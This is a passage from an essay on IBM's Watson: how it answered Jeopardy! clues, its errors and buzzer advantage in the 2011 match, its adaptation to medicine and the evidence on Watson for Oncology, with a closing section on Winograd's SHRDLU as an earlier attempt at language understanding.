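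Ferrucci and colleagues show how three of these scorers handled the pardon clue, whose answer is Nixon. One passage Watson retrieved reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counted the words the clue and the passage shared, giving more weight to rarer words. Another measured the longest stretch of similar text, which was the date. Both found a good match but rated "Ford" almost as highly as "Nixon", because the passage contains both names. The third compared grammatical structure. The correct answer is the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Nixon scored well and Ford did not.

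Word overlap was therefore enough to find the right passage and narrow the choice to two presidents, and only the choice between them required grammar. If the clue had been about who *issued* a pardon on that date, it would have shared nearly the same words with the passage, but the answer would have been Ford. None of these scorers needed any information about what a pardon is, such as the fact that it spares someone punishment.

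Some of the others did use simple facts about the world. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a comparison of dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, a plain search favoured Bolivia because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile, but geographical data and better passages put Argentina ahead.

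Finally, Watson merged different names for the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined all the scores. The programmers used machine learning, rather than their own judgment, to set how much each score counted. They ran Watson on old clues with known answers to find which scores best predicted a right answer, with separate weights for different kinds of clue. Watson then ranked its answers and gave a confidence estimate for each. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014), Watson normally pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top answer was above about 50 percent. This threshold could change a lot near the end of a game. In one practice game it fell to zero because a wrong answer would have left Watson no worse off than not answering.

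### How the accuracy rose

The team first spent many months programming techniques from the research literature into a conventional system, with little effect. They adopted the DeepQA design in late 2007 and described their progress after that as "incremental but steady".

| System | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, after four weeks' adaptation | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, mid-2008 | 100% | Above 50% |
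| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |

Between the end of 2008 and 2010, Watson's correct answers rose from about 49 to about 60 per 100 clues (0.7 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.85). The team tested Watson without opponents, whereas the figures for human winners count only clues on which they beat two other people to the buzzer. So Watson's 70 percent answer rate doesn't show that it could answer more clues than a champion.

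No single technique produced these gains. Ferrucci and colleagues report that the effect of any one algorithm changed as they added others that overlapped with it. DeepQA let them add a new scorer, retrain the weights and measure whether the whole system improved. They ran more than 5,500 such experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. At the end of 2008, Watson still took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

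Aaronson (2011), a computer scientist who discussed the match on his blog, found people around MIT very sceptical that the team had built a general question-answering system rather than just a machine for playing *Jeopardy!* The team had tried DeepQA on TREC's questions, which have a much simpler form. In 2008 it answered about 35 percent of them correctly without any changes. A few weeks later, after the team had added some components from PIQUANT and another older system and retrained the weights on TREC questions, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Neither older system had reached 50 percent. By 2010 the figures were 51 percent without adaptation and 67 percent with it.

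This is some evidence for an incremental route, in which a limited system is steadily extended until it reaches full understanding. But the system was extended only from one set of factoid questions to another. Ferrucci and colleagues also noted in 2010 that progress on *Jeopardy!* itself was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very difficult or affected few clues.

### The match and its errors

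Before going on television, Watson played 73 practice games against fairly typical former contestants and won 64 percent. It then played 55 games against much stronger players and won 71 percent. The televised match, against Jennings and another great champion, Brad Rutter, consisted of two games shown over three evenings in February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

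Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, in Final Jeopardy, where contestants bet after seeing only the category. The category was "U.S. Cities", and contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

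CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reported several reasons for Watson's answer of Toronto, given by David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team. Watson gave category titles little weight because they only weakly suggest what kind of answer to expect, and the clue itself did not contain the words "U.S. city". Several American towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* pointed out that Toronto, Illinois, is too small to have an airport.

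These reasons explain why Watson did not rule Toronto out, but not why Toronto seemed to fit. The blog post *Watson, come here, I want you* observed that one of Toronto's airports is called Pearson and the other is officially named after a hero of the *First* World War. Chris Welty, another member of the team, suspected that the clue's second half, "its second largest, for a World War II battle", caused the error. It makes sense only if the reader supplies the missing words "airport" and "was named" from the first half, as people do without noticing.

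The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, by a former colleague of the team, reports that Watson at first used categories to limit its answers, which would have ruled out the wrong answer "Toronto", but that the researchers turned this feature off. Limiting answers strictly by category would have caused trouble with other clues, since some category titles are puns, such as "tutu much" for clues about ballet. A human contestant can tell which titles are puns and which, like "U.S. Cities," are literal.

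Watson bet only $947, but it placed the bet before it received the clue, so the small amount doesn't show that it recognised its own ignorance of the answer. Tesauro and colleagues explain that Watson estimated its chances from the category title alone, using its record on thousands of old categories, and then took the scores into account. They name US cities as one of the categories in which its estimate was unusually low. Its confidence estimates do show doubt about the clue itself. They were 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago, low enough that Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue.

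Watson also sometimes gave the wrong type of answer. When a clue asked for the period of art that completed a museum's name, it answered "Picasso". IEEE Spectrum noticed that the right answer, "modern art", was on Watson's list with a low probability. Ferrucci and colleagues had already identified matching candidates to answer types as a common source of serious errors. Watson's scoring weighed type alongside many other considerations, so a painter's name could rank first if enough other evidence favoured it. The human contestants also got this clue wrong, but according to Gizmodo they were looking for a more specific period, so they had understood that the clue asked for a period.

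On a third clue, which The New Atlantis lists among the match's oddities, Watson had the wrong answer but did not press the buzzer. The category was "Literary Character APB" (an all-points bulletin is a police alert for a suspect), and the clue named three victims from the Harry Potter novels and ended with, "he'd be easier to catch if you'd just name him!" Watson's confidence was 37 percent for Harry Potter and 20 percent for Voldemort, the right answer. Presumably texts that mention the victims nearly always mention Harry Potter as well. As with Ford and Nixon, word overlap was not enough to determine who did what to whom, but this time Watson found nothing else that was. Any reader of the books would have recognized Voldemort from the joke at the end, because most of the characters are afraid to say his name.

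### Did the buzzer decide the match?

In an essay excerpted in Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011), Jennings wrote after the match that buzzing quickly wins more games than thinking quickly, even when all the players are human. Many viewers thought Watson had won by buzzing faster.

A light tells human contestants when they may press, and pressing too early locks them out for a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal instead. An IBM employee told The New Republic that Watson had originally buzzed in electronically as well, but that IBM decided this was too unfair and gave it a mechanical finger to press a real button. The finger was still faster than human reactions. Ferrucci defended the arrangement by pointing out that people could time their press to the moment the host stopped speaking, which Watson could not do because it had no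 hearing. The blogger dreeves (2011), in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, accepted that both sides had an advantage but thought it would be "quite a coincidence" if the two cancelled out.

Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when both human opponents were also trying to answer, Watson won the buzz about 80 percent of the time against average contestants, 73 percent against champions and 70 percent against the highest-ranked players. If all three players had been equally fast, Watson would have won 33 percent of the time. The estimates came largely from Watson's practice games, in which people were free to anticipate the signal, so they already account for Ferrucci's point about anticipation.

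A rough calculation shows how much Watson's advantage on the buzzer mattered. In the IBM team's model, the best human players try to answer 85.5 percent of clues, with 91.5 percent precision. Suppose Watson tries to answer 70 percent, as in the 2010 tests, the players decide independently, and chance settles who buzzes in first. Watson would then answer about 27 percent of the clues and each human about 36 percent, with the humans answering more accurately. If Watson instead wins at least 70 percent of contested buzzes, its share rises to about half. Watson had improved by the time of the match, so this doesn't prove that it would have lost with an even buzzer, but it supports Aaronson's view that the contest would have been much closer.

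Watson also had an advantage in strategy. The board hides a few Daily Doubles, clues that let the contestant who finds them place a large bet. Watson calculated where they were likely to be and how much to bet. In the team's simulations, its strategies together raised its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent.

Watson's speed on the buzzer probably accounts for the size of its victory and may account for the victory itself, but it does not explain the rise from 13 percent precision to a level at which speed could matter. With the same speed, PIQUANT would have been wrong more often than right even on the clues it was most confident about. The tests without opponents are therefore better evidence of Watson's ability than the match.

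### Watson and the six requirements

| Requirement | Watson in 2011 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grammar and word meaning | Partly met | Could tell who pardoned whom, but gave a painter as a period of art |
| 2. World knowledge and common sense | Many facts, little common sense | Answered most clues from stored text, but could draw few conclusions from it |
| 3. A situation model | Not met | Separate checks on dates and places only |
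| 4. Grounding | Not met | Received nothing but text |
| 5. Grasp of the speaker's intention and of common ground | Barely met | Had special routines for familiar kinds of puzzle |
| 6. Learning from what one reads or is told | Met to a small degree | Became about 4 percent more accurate in the course of a category |

Watson's store of facts was far larger than any contestant's, but having a fact in a text is different from being able to use it. The journalist Stephen Baker, who spent a year with the team, made this point in an interview with Cook, in *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He compared Watson with HALO, a project to build a program that could pass high-school chemistry exams. HALO's builders had taught it how chemicals relate to one another, so it would reason from the fact that water freezes at 0 degrees centigrade. Watson could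 easily find the same fact but could conclude nothing from it. However, HALO was expensive to teach and covered little except chemistry.

One of Watson's practice answers shows how little common sense it had. Ferrucci told NOVA's *Watson on Jeopardy!* that the team once asked it what grasshoppers eat, and it answered "kosher". It had probably found texts about whether Jewish dietary law allows eating grasshoppers.

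Watson had no situation model. If someone had typed in the restaurant story and asked whether the man ate his hamburger, Watson would have looked for existing passages that supported a candidate answer, and no encyclopedia mentions this man. Its checks on dates and places might count as fragments of a situation model, but each only tested a single candidate. Watson did not combine them into a representation of who did what, where and why. Ferrucci's example of the difficulty was a question about which way a standing person should look to see wainscoting, the wooden panelling on the lower part of a wall. People can work this out by imagining themselves in the room.

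Ferrucci was blunt about computers' lack of grounding. He told NOVA that a computer understands language as you might understand a foreign language that you could learn only from dictionaries written in it. Harnad's Chinese dictionary is nearly the same comparison. The words are not connected to experiences or emotions, Ferrucci said: "They're just connected to one another." Some months after the match, Ferrucci (2011) wrote in *Computers Are Not Humans* that computers have only the symbols and "not their human meaning".

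The fifth requirement is harder to judge because so many clues depend on wordplay. Some categories ask for two answers that overlap. One clue combined a Beatles film with a zombie film, and the answer was "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". Watson had routines for splitting such clues and joining the two answers, so it could give the answer the clue's writer intended, but largely because its programmers had worked out the intention in advance. When the hint was new, as with Voldemort, Watson could miss it.

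Watson also lacked the other contestants' knowledge of what had just happened in the game. In a category about decades, Jennings answered a clue with the twenties, the host told him he was wrong, and Watson then gave the same answer. IBM sent Watson the clues as text, but not its opponents' mistakes. A transcript would have easily fixed this error, provided that Watson could match "the twenties" with "1920s", but it would not have enabled Watson to follow a conversation.

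Watson did learn a little from being told the correct answer, which it received as text after each clue. An IBM blog post noted that its candidate answers improved on the fourth and fifth clues about decades. Tesauro and colleagues describe this as learning what kind of answer a category requires. This is useful on a quiz show, but it is much narrower than what a human contestant does when the host explains how to decode postal abbreviations.

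### What the experts concluded

Nearly everyone admired the engineering. Lillian Lee, who works on language processing at Cornell, called Watson "an absolutely extraordinary achievement" in Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact*. Lee thought Watson could not be dismissed as brute force, as some observers had dismissed IBM's Deep Blue when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Watson used machine learning to work out how to assess and combine very different kinds of evidence. Baker considered its grasp of tricky English impressive but an incremental improvement, "not a breakthrough". This is compatible with Lee's praise, which was mainly for the whole system's performance rather than its handling of English. Ferrucci himself thought the breakthrough was in how his team had combined existing techniques.

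Researchers agreed less about whether Watson understood language. Before the match, NOVA spoke to Ferrucci, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Brooks thought it didn't matter whether Watson won, because the real advance was "being able to be in the game". He said that people used to think computers could never understand puns and wordplay, and that Ferrucci's team now had them understanding both. Ferrucci disagreed, making his comparison to the foreign dictionaries. Brooks answered "Yet" when Ferrucci added that the computer did not appreciate what any of the words represented.

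Von Ahn also thought that competing with the best players was a bigger achievement than beating them, but he stressed that computers still lacked a great deal. For example, he said, they could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a picture, which a three-year-old can do. Computers overcame that limit within a few years.

John Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Watson and concluded that it manipulated symbols without understanding them. His argument applies to any computer program, however well it performs, so it doesn't help us decide which abilities Watson had and which it lacked.

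The blogger dreeves argued that humans always understand what a clue is asking but often don't know the answer, while Watson nearly always had the answer somewhere but often failed to understand the question. IBM's figures partly support him. When Watson attempted every clue, it got about a third of them wrong. The right answer was missing from its top 250 candidates for about 15 percent of clues, so in roughly half of its failures it must have found the right answer but ranked another above it. Dreeves thought Watson had made only tiny progress towards "true natural language understanding", by which he meant normal conversation. This seems right on the fifth requirement, but he gives Watson too little credit on the first.

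Ferrucci's wording about Watson became harsher over time. In 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that in its first stage "the system attempts to understand what the question is asking". After the match he said that they had "only scratched the surface" of language understanding. He later told Lorica (2017), in *Language understanding remains one of AI's grand challenges*, that Watson "did not actually try to build an understanding" but used patterns of words to work out which phrases might mean the same. He was then running Elemental Cognition, a company trying a different method, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. But his description fits his team's 2010 account of the scorers.

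In the discussion below his blog post, Aaronson asked how many more steps as large as the one from chess to *Jeopardy!* would be needed to pass the Turing test. He suggested 100 or 1,000, but admitted that the question was ill-posed. Soon after the match, Ferrucci said that his team had stopped pursuing ever smaller gains from parsers and similar components, and wanted Watson to learn from context and from its users instead. That would add the sixth requirement to the existing system. Later, at Elemental Cognition, he started from the third requirement, a situation model. The new system was to build a model of how the world works by reading and by asking human experts questions, which he called "very different" from what Watson did. Ferrucci had thus decided that a situation model needed a new design, while IBM continued to extend Watson.

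## Watson in medicine: a test of extending a question-answering system

Soon after the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM began adapting Watson to medicine. This was a serious trial of the incremental route, because the team could keep the pipeline that searched texts, scored evidence and estimated confidence, and add medical knowledge and any other abilities the work required. By the time IBM sold its health business eleven years later, its researchers had made Watson better at medical questions by adding parts to it. But the advice in the cancer product that hospitals bought came from doctors rather than from texts Watson had processed, so we can learn less about the incremental route from how that product fared than one might expect.

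### From clues to patients

Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) describes an early demonstration in which Watson received facts about a patient a few at a time, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. Its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behcet's disease, which inflames blood vessels, and finally to Lyme disease, with 73 percent confidence. Only Watson's top answer counted on the quiz show, but a doctor needs the whole ranked list, since 73 percent confidence in Lyme disease leaves more than one chance in four that the patient has something else. The doctor also needs to see the evidence for each diagnosis. Slides by Eliot Siegel, a Baltimore radiologist who worked with the IBM team, list the kinds of evidence Watson was to weigh, including symptoms, family history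 and current medications.

Another set of Siegel's slides, hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, divides the adaptation into content, training and function. For content, the team gave Watson medical textbooks, journals, guidelines and reference works such as the Merck Manual. For training, Watson had to learn new weights for its scoring programs, because the scores that best predict a right answer on a quiz show may not be the best predictors in medicine. The team had 5,000 training questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. For function, the team wrote new components, such as software that recognised terms from a standard medical vocabulary.

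Doctor's Dilemma questions look a lot like *Jeopardy!* clues. For example, "Familial adenomatous polyposis is caused by mutations of this gene" specifies the type of answer, a gene, and one sentence in a textbook could supply the answer, APC. Such questions suited Watson well, but patients' problems rarely come in this form.

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives a more realistic case. A 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has worsening kidney failure. Her haemoglobin is low, and her red blood cells are normal in size and colour. The task is to identify the problem. Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia. The kidneys produce a hormone, erythropoietin, and a shortage of it causes anaemia with normal-sized cells, so her failing kidneys are probably making too little. A textbook will contain each of these medical facts, but perhaps not all in one place, and they still have to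 be applied to this patient.

To handle such cases, the IBM team built WatsonPaths around Watson. WatsonPaths picks out the facts in the description and turns them into short questions, such as what type 1 diabetes causes. It sends these to Watson and links the answers to the facts in a graph, using Watson's confidence as the initial strength of each link. It then calculates which diagnosis the graph as a whole supports best. The team got the idea from medical experts, many of whom drew such graphs when asked how they would solve a case.

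Lally and colleagues compared three systems on 500 multiple-choice practice questions for medical exams. Guessing would have scored about 20 percent.

| System | All 500 questions | The 156 that asked for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

WatsonPaths answered 30 more questions correctly than Watson alone. According to Lally and colleagues, it did better when one fact ruled out a diagnosis that otherwise looked likely, or when the obvious diagnosis left a symptom unexplained. These cases require combining several facts about one person, which Watson did not do on *Jeopardy!* The graph was therefore a crude situation model, and the team had added it to Watson without building a new system.

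It was crude because it could hold only statements that are true or false, such as "the patient has a rash". Lally and colleagues acknowledged that explicit reasoning about things, events and the relations between them would need "a major extension". They also doubted that doing well on the US medical licensing exam required reasoning about events in time. But Siegel's slides list changes in a patient's symptoms over time among the things Watson needed to take into account. If both are right, the exam did not test something Watson needed in a hospital.

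### Patient records and the MD Anderson project

An exam question is also much easier to read than a patient's record, because its author has chosen the facts and written them in full sentences. Even so, only 71 percent of the facts and relations WatsonPaths extracted from exam questions were correct, and it found only 65 percent of those it should have.

Siegel's slides describe what the team found in real patient records, including those of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nobody could search the records for a word such as "rash". Most of the information was in free text, full of misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations. Doctors had pasted the same laboratory results into one note after another. They had also added entries to each patient's problem list but seldom deleted any, so some lists contained contradictory entries.

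In October 2013, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system based on Watson. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), it was to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials. By February 2017 the project was on hold, after the hospital had spent $62.1 million.

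*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, quotes the project's leader, Lynda Chin, as saying that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team spent countless hours on it, but she considered the shortage of data a bigger obstacle. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many if the aim is to find the small groups who respond to a drug or suffer a particular side effect.

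The University of Texas's audit of the project is little help in deciding whether the system worked. The auditors did not evaluate its scientific or functional capabilities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. They found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). An IBM spokesperson called the pilot "a success". Chin's account is more informative about the technology, but the audit criticised her management, so she had a reason to stress other causes.

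### How Watson for Oncology got its advice

IBM developed its main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the program listed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), along with relevant studies.

STAT found that these recommendations came entirely from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors, although many users thought they came from the medical literature or from patients around the world. Watson searched the literature only to find studies to show alongside the advice. The doctors ranked the relevant features of patients' histories and checked Watson's answers to test cases. Engineers then tuned the output "until it agrees with the doctors' judgment", according to a news report reposted by Low (2018).

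STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what it should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," the radiation specialist said, but the doctors had to assign a colour anyway. Watson had been able to learn *Jeopardy!* from old clues with known answers, but nobody knew the right answer for some of these patients, so it learned what Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred. Even the later training on real cases used the doctors' preferences rather than whether the patients had lived longer.

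Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, described one confusing result. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a taxane, a kind of drug he normally used only when it had. Watson displayed a supporting study, but the patients in that study had cancer that *had* spread. The study presumably matched on the drug and the disease, and the program did not detect that it was about the wrong patients. The mistake resembles Watson's trouble with clues in which word overlap pointed to the wrong person. Kang could not ask Watson why it chose the drug, because it could display studies but not explain its recommendations.

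In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides that reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* notes that the slides attributed the errors largely to training on a few "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients. According to Fortune (2018), no patients were harmed, and IBM said the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" of a product that by then covered 13 cancers.

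### Why agreement is not benefit

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the percentage of cases in which it agreed with a hospital's doctors. These doctors were often a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. Wu, Aseem and colleagues reviewed 26 concordance studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) and found rates from 23.2 to 95.8 percent.

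Some of this variation comes from the definition of agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies. Agreement was about 82 percent if a board's choice could be green or orange, but 53 percent if only green counted. In seven of the studies, with 1,738 patients, the boards chose a treatment that Watson advised against in almost 10 percent of cases, and one that it did not offer in another 6 percent.

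Disagreement did not always mean that Watson was wrong. A review of cases in China, cited in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, found that cost was the main reason for disagreement. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases, and its cancer centre's director complained that Watson relied too much on American studies. The engineers had tailored Watson to one New York hospital, so its agreement rate at other hospitals depended largely on how closely their practices and budgets resembled that hospital's.

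High agreement would not have shown that patients benefited either. If Watson and a board agree on 90 patients out of 100, those 90 would have had the same treatment without Watson. Any improvement in treatment has to come from the other ten, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right about them. A randomised trial could have compared patients' outcomes with and without Watson's advice, but none of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues combined was a randomised trial.

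Agreeing with doctors also does not require much understanding of language. Wu and colleagues found that simple decision trees, which follow a guideline's rules step by step, generally agreed with doctors more often than Watson did. One matched a tumour board's decisions in 99 percent of prostate cancer cases, although another matched only 45 percent for a type of skin cancer. The comparison was uneven because these programs mostly encoded guidelines that the doctors were already following, but they achieved these results without reading medical articles.

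IBM had a reasonable case that Watson could be useful without beating specialists. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly all the time. Advice that matched a good tumour board's could be a great improvement there. A doctor at a hospital group in India said that for every case its board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Other doctors told STAT that the program saved them hours of searching for studies. But nobody had measured whether patients did better. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, told STAT that a trial was no more necessary than a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because everyone knows what happens without a parachute, while most patients without Watson still had a doctor. Martin Kohn, IBM's former chief medical scientist, said that "merely proving that you have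 powerful technology is not sufficient," in a remark quoted in Futurism's *Digital Doctors*. He wanted proof that the technology would make patients' lives better.

### Which parts of the *Jeopardy!* system survived

IBM used the Watson name for several quite different systems. A 2017 account in IBM Redbooks, the company's series of technical guides, describes how IBM had changed the quiz-show design, mainly for customer service.

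| Part of the *Jeopardy!* system | Medical question answering | Watson for Oncology | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching texts for possible answers | Kept, with medical sources | Replaced by doctors' recommendations | Kept for unusual questions; common ones got prepared replies |
| Finding and scoring evidence for each answer | Kept | Studies shown with the advice, but did not determine it | Dropped |
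| Learning from examples with known answers | Kept, with medical questions | Kept, with doctors' preferences as the answers | Kept, with examples from each business |

In customer service, about a dozen kinds of request might make up 80 percent of requests. When a customer complained that they couldn't log in, the program only had to classify this as a password problem and give a prepared reply. IBM accepted that scoring evidence might have improved answers to rarer questions, but decided that getting products running quickly mattered more.

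The quiz-show team had planned something different. In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) expected each new subject to require new inventions at first, but less research over time as the stock of components grew. WatsonPaths roughly followed this plan. The commercial products instead narrowed the task until Watson could do it without the abilities it lacked.

### Three explanations for the outcome

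By 2018, more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a medical marketing publication. In 2022 IBM sold its health business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, and the business became Merative. People have blamed Watson's troubles in medicine on its lack of understanding, a lack of good data, and IBM's management.

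The best evidence that Watson lacked understanding is its trouble with reading. Chin's team struggled with patients' notes, and Watson also had trouble using research papers as doctors do. According to BigDATAwire (2021), Mark Kris, who led the training at Sloan Kettering, pointed out that a doctor may change a treatment because of a detail that isn't the main point of a study. To notice that detail, the doctor has to imagine what it would mean for the patients on the ward. In *An Interview With Erik Mueller, Co-Creator of Watson*, Mueller, one of three researchers in charge of preparing Watson for medicine, said after leaving IBM that understanding narratives was "as far from being solved today as it ever was".

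However, the lack of language understanding only partly explains the fate of Watson for Oncology. At a Florida hospital, a nurse typed in the patients' details, so the program did not have to read their notes. The Danish and Korean complaints were about American preferences and insurance, and would have remained even if the program had read notes perfectly. The lack of understanding better explains why IBM couldn't deliver the machine it had advertised, which would form its own advice from the literature, and had to rely on Sloan Kettering's doctors.

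Scarce data is the most convincing explanation for Watson's failure to discover better treatments. Even a system that read perfectly could not have learned from Sloan Kettering's preferences which patients would live longer under some other treatment. Ferrucci and Brown had warned that the method needed plenty of training data, and many treatment decisions had no known correct answer. Slides from IBM executives, which attributed the unsafe advice to training on invented patients, also support this explanation, but the executives may have preferred to blame the training rather than the design.

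Watson needed some of its data because it lacked the sixth requirement, learning from what one reads or is told. Kris told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed worldwide within a week, after a presentation at a conference. Doctors could hear the result and treat their next patient differently, but to change Watson, Kris said, "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases."

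There is also strong evidence of commercial and organisational failure. IBM sold the program to hospitals around the world before any independent study had tested whether it helped patients, and its executives encouraged the belief that the advice came from vast amounts of data. IBM also spent about $4 billion on health-data companies that then shrank, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. Better management could have produced a more modest product and an honest trial, but it would not have enabled Watson to understand text.

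Medical programs had failed commercially before, even when their advice was good. Siegel's slides describe MYCIN, a Stanford program with about 600 rules for treating infections. It proposed acceptable treatment in 69 percent of cases, better than most specialists, but hospitals never used it, largely because entering a patient's details took more than half an hour. The sale of Watson's health business is therefore weak evidence against the incremental route. WatsonPaths is a fairer test. The team added a simple situation model and raised the score, but the system still got more than half of the exam questions wrong, and Lally and colleagues thought the biggest further gains would have to come from improving Watson itself.

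## SHRDLU, Cyc and NELL: three attempts to grow understanding from a limited start

IBM gave Watson facts first and tried to add other abilities later, as it did in medicine. Three other projects started from different places, and each had a different obstacle to growth. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, could hold a conversation, but only about toy blocks. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was supposed to get common sense first and learn to read afterwards. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, read the web around the clock from the beginning, but only for simple facts.

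### SHRDLU: a full conversation about blocks

In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) hoped that people would one day talk to computers as they talk to a librarian or a research assistant. He thought early translation programs had failed because they had no knowledge of what the texts were about. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) gives the example of "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". The sentences look the same grammatically, but people know that rivers don't buy things, so they take the second to say where someone bought the fish. Since nobody could give a program such knowledge about everything, Winograd chose a subject small enough to cover thoroughly. His program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated robot arm on a screen that also showed a table, a box and some coloured blocks and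 pyramids.

The published conversation begins with the request "Pick up a big red block." SHRDLU first parsed this as a command with the verb "pick up" and an object made up of "a", "big", "red" and "block". It then turned the words into small programs. "A big red block" became a search for something that was a block, red and big. If a candidate failed one of these tests, the search went back and tried another. The program for "pick up" checked whether the request was for one object or several, because "Pick up all of your toys" would mean putting them away in the box.

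SHRDLU then planned how to pick up the red block. Its hand had to be empty, and the block had to have nothing on top. A green block was on the red one, so SHRDLU created a subgoal of clearing the red block, found a free space and moved the green block there. Then it picked up the red block and replied "OK."

SHRDLU kept a record of its goals and could use it to explain its actions, whereas Watson's cancer product, forty years later, could not explain its choice of a drug. Later in the conversation with SHRDLU, the user asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, and it answered that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. The user kept asking why, and each answer moved one step up the chain of goals: to clear off a red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to."

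Within its tiny world, SHRDLU met all six requirements to some extent. It had a complete situation model of statements such as "B1 is a block" and "B1 supports B2". Its words were connected to simulated objects that it could move, though it had no camera. It showed some grasp of the speaker's intention by treating "Will you please stack up both of the red blocks...?" as a request, and by asking which of two meanings of "on top of" the user had in mind. It could also learn from what it was told. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU answered that there were none, and then built one on request. When the user said that he owned nothing that supported a pyramid, SHRDLU concluded that the box wasn't his, because there was a pyramid in it.

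In 1971 Winograd wrote that his language programs did "not depend on any special subject matter" and that people had already adapted them to other uses. The claim was reasonable for the grammar, but word meanings were harder to transfer. Even in the blocks world, "contain" needed two definitions, one for a box with a cube inside it and one for a stack with a cube as one of its parts. Outside that world, a letter can contain a threat and a drink can contain alcohol, and a programmer would have to define each use.

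Winograd also held that a concept's meaning depends on its connections with all the others. If so, the work grows faster than the vocabulary. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2), while ten thousand form about 50 million. Most pairs would need no attention, but someone would have to find the ones that do.

In 1974 Winograd told an audience in Tokyo that he would do many things in SHRDLU very differently. He pointed out that translating a newspaper would require building in all the knowledge a reader brings to it. He later became much more critical. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores argued that programmers have to decide beforehand which objects and properties matter, whereas people understand language against a background of experience they can never fully spell out. In a 1991 interview he complained that the pressure to give impressive demonstrations had led AI researchers to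 build "Potemkin villages", with too little behind them to work more generally.

The 1986 objection, that much of this knowledge cannot be written down at all, is the more serious one. If the only problem were the amount of knowledge, enough people with enough time could solve it. Lenat's Cyc project came closer than any other to testing the objection.

### Cyc: writing down common sense

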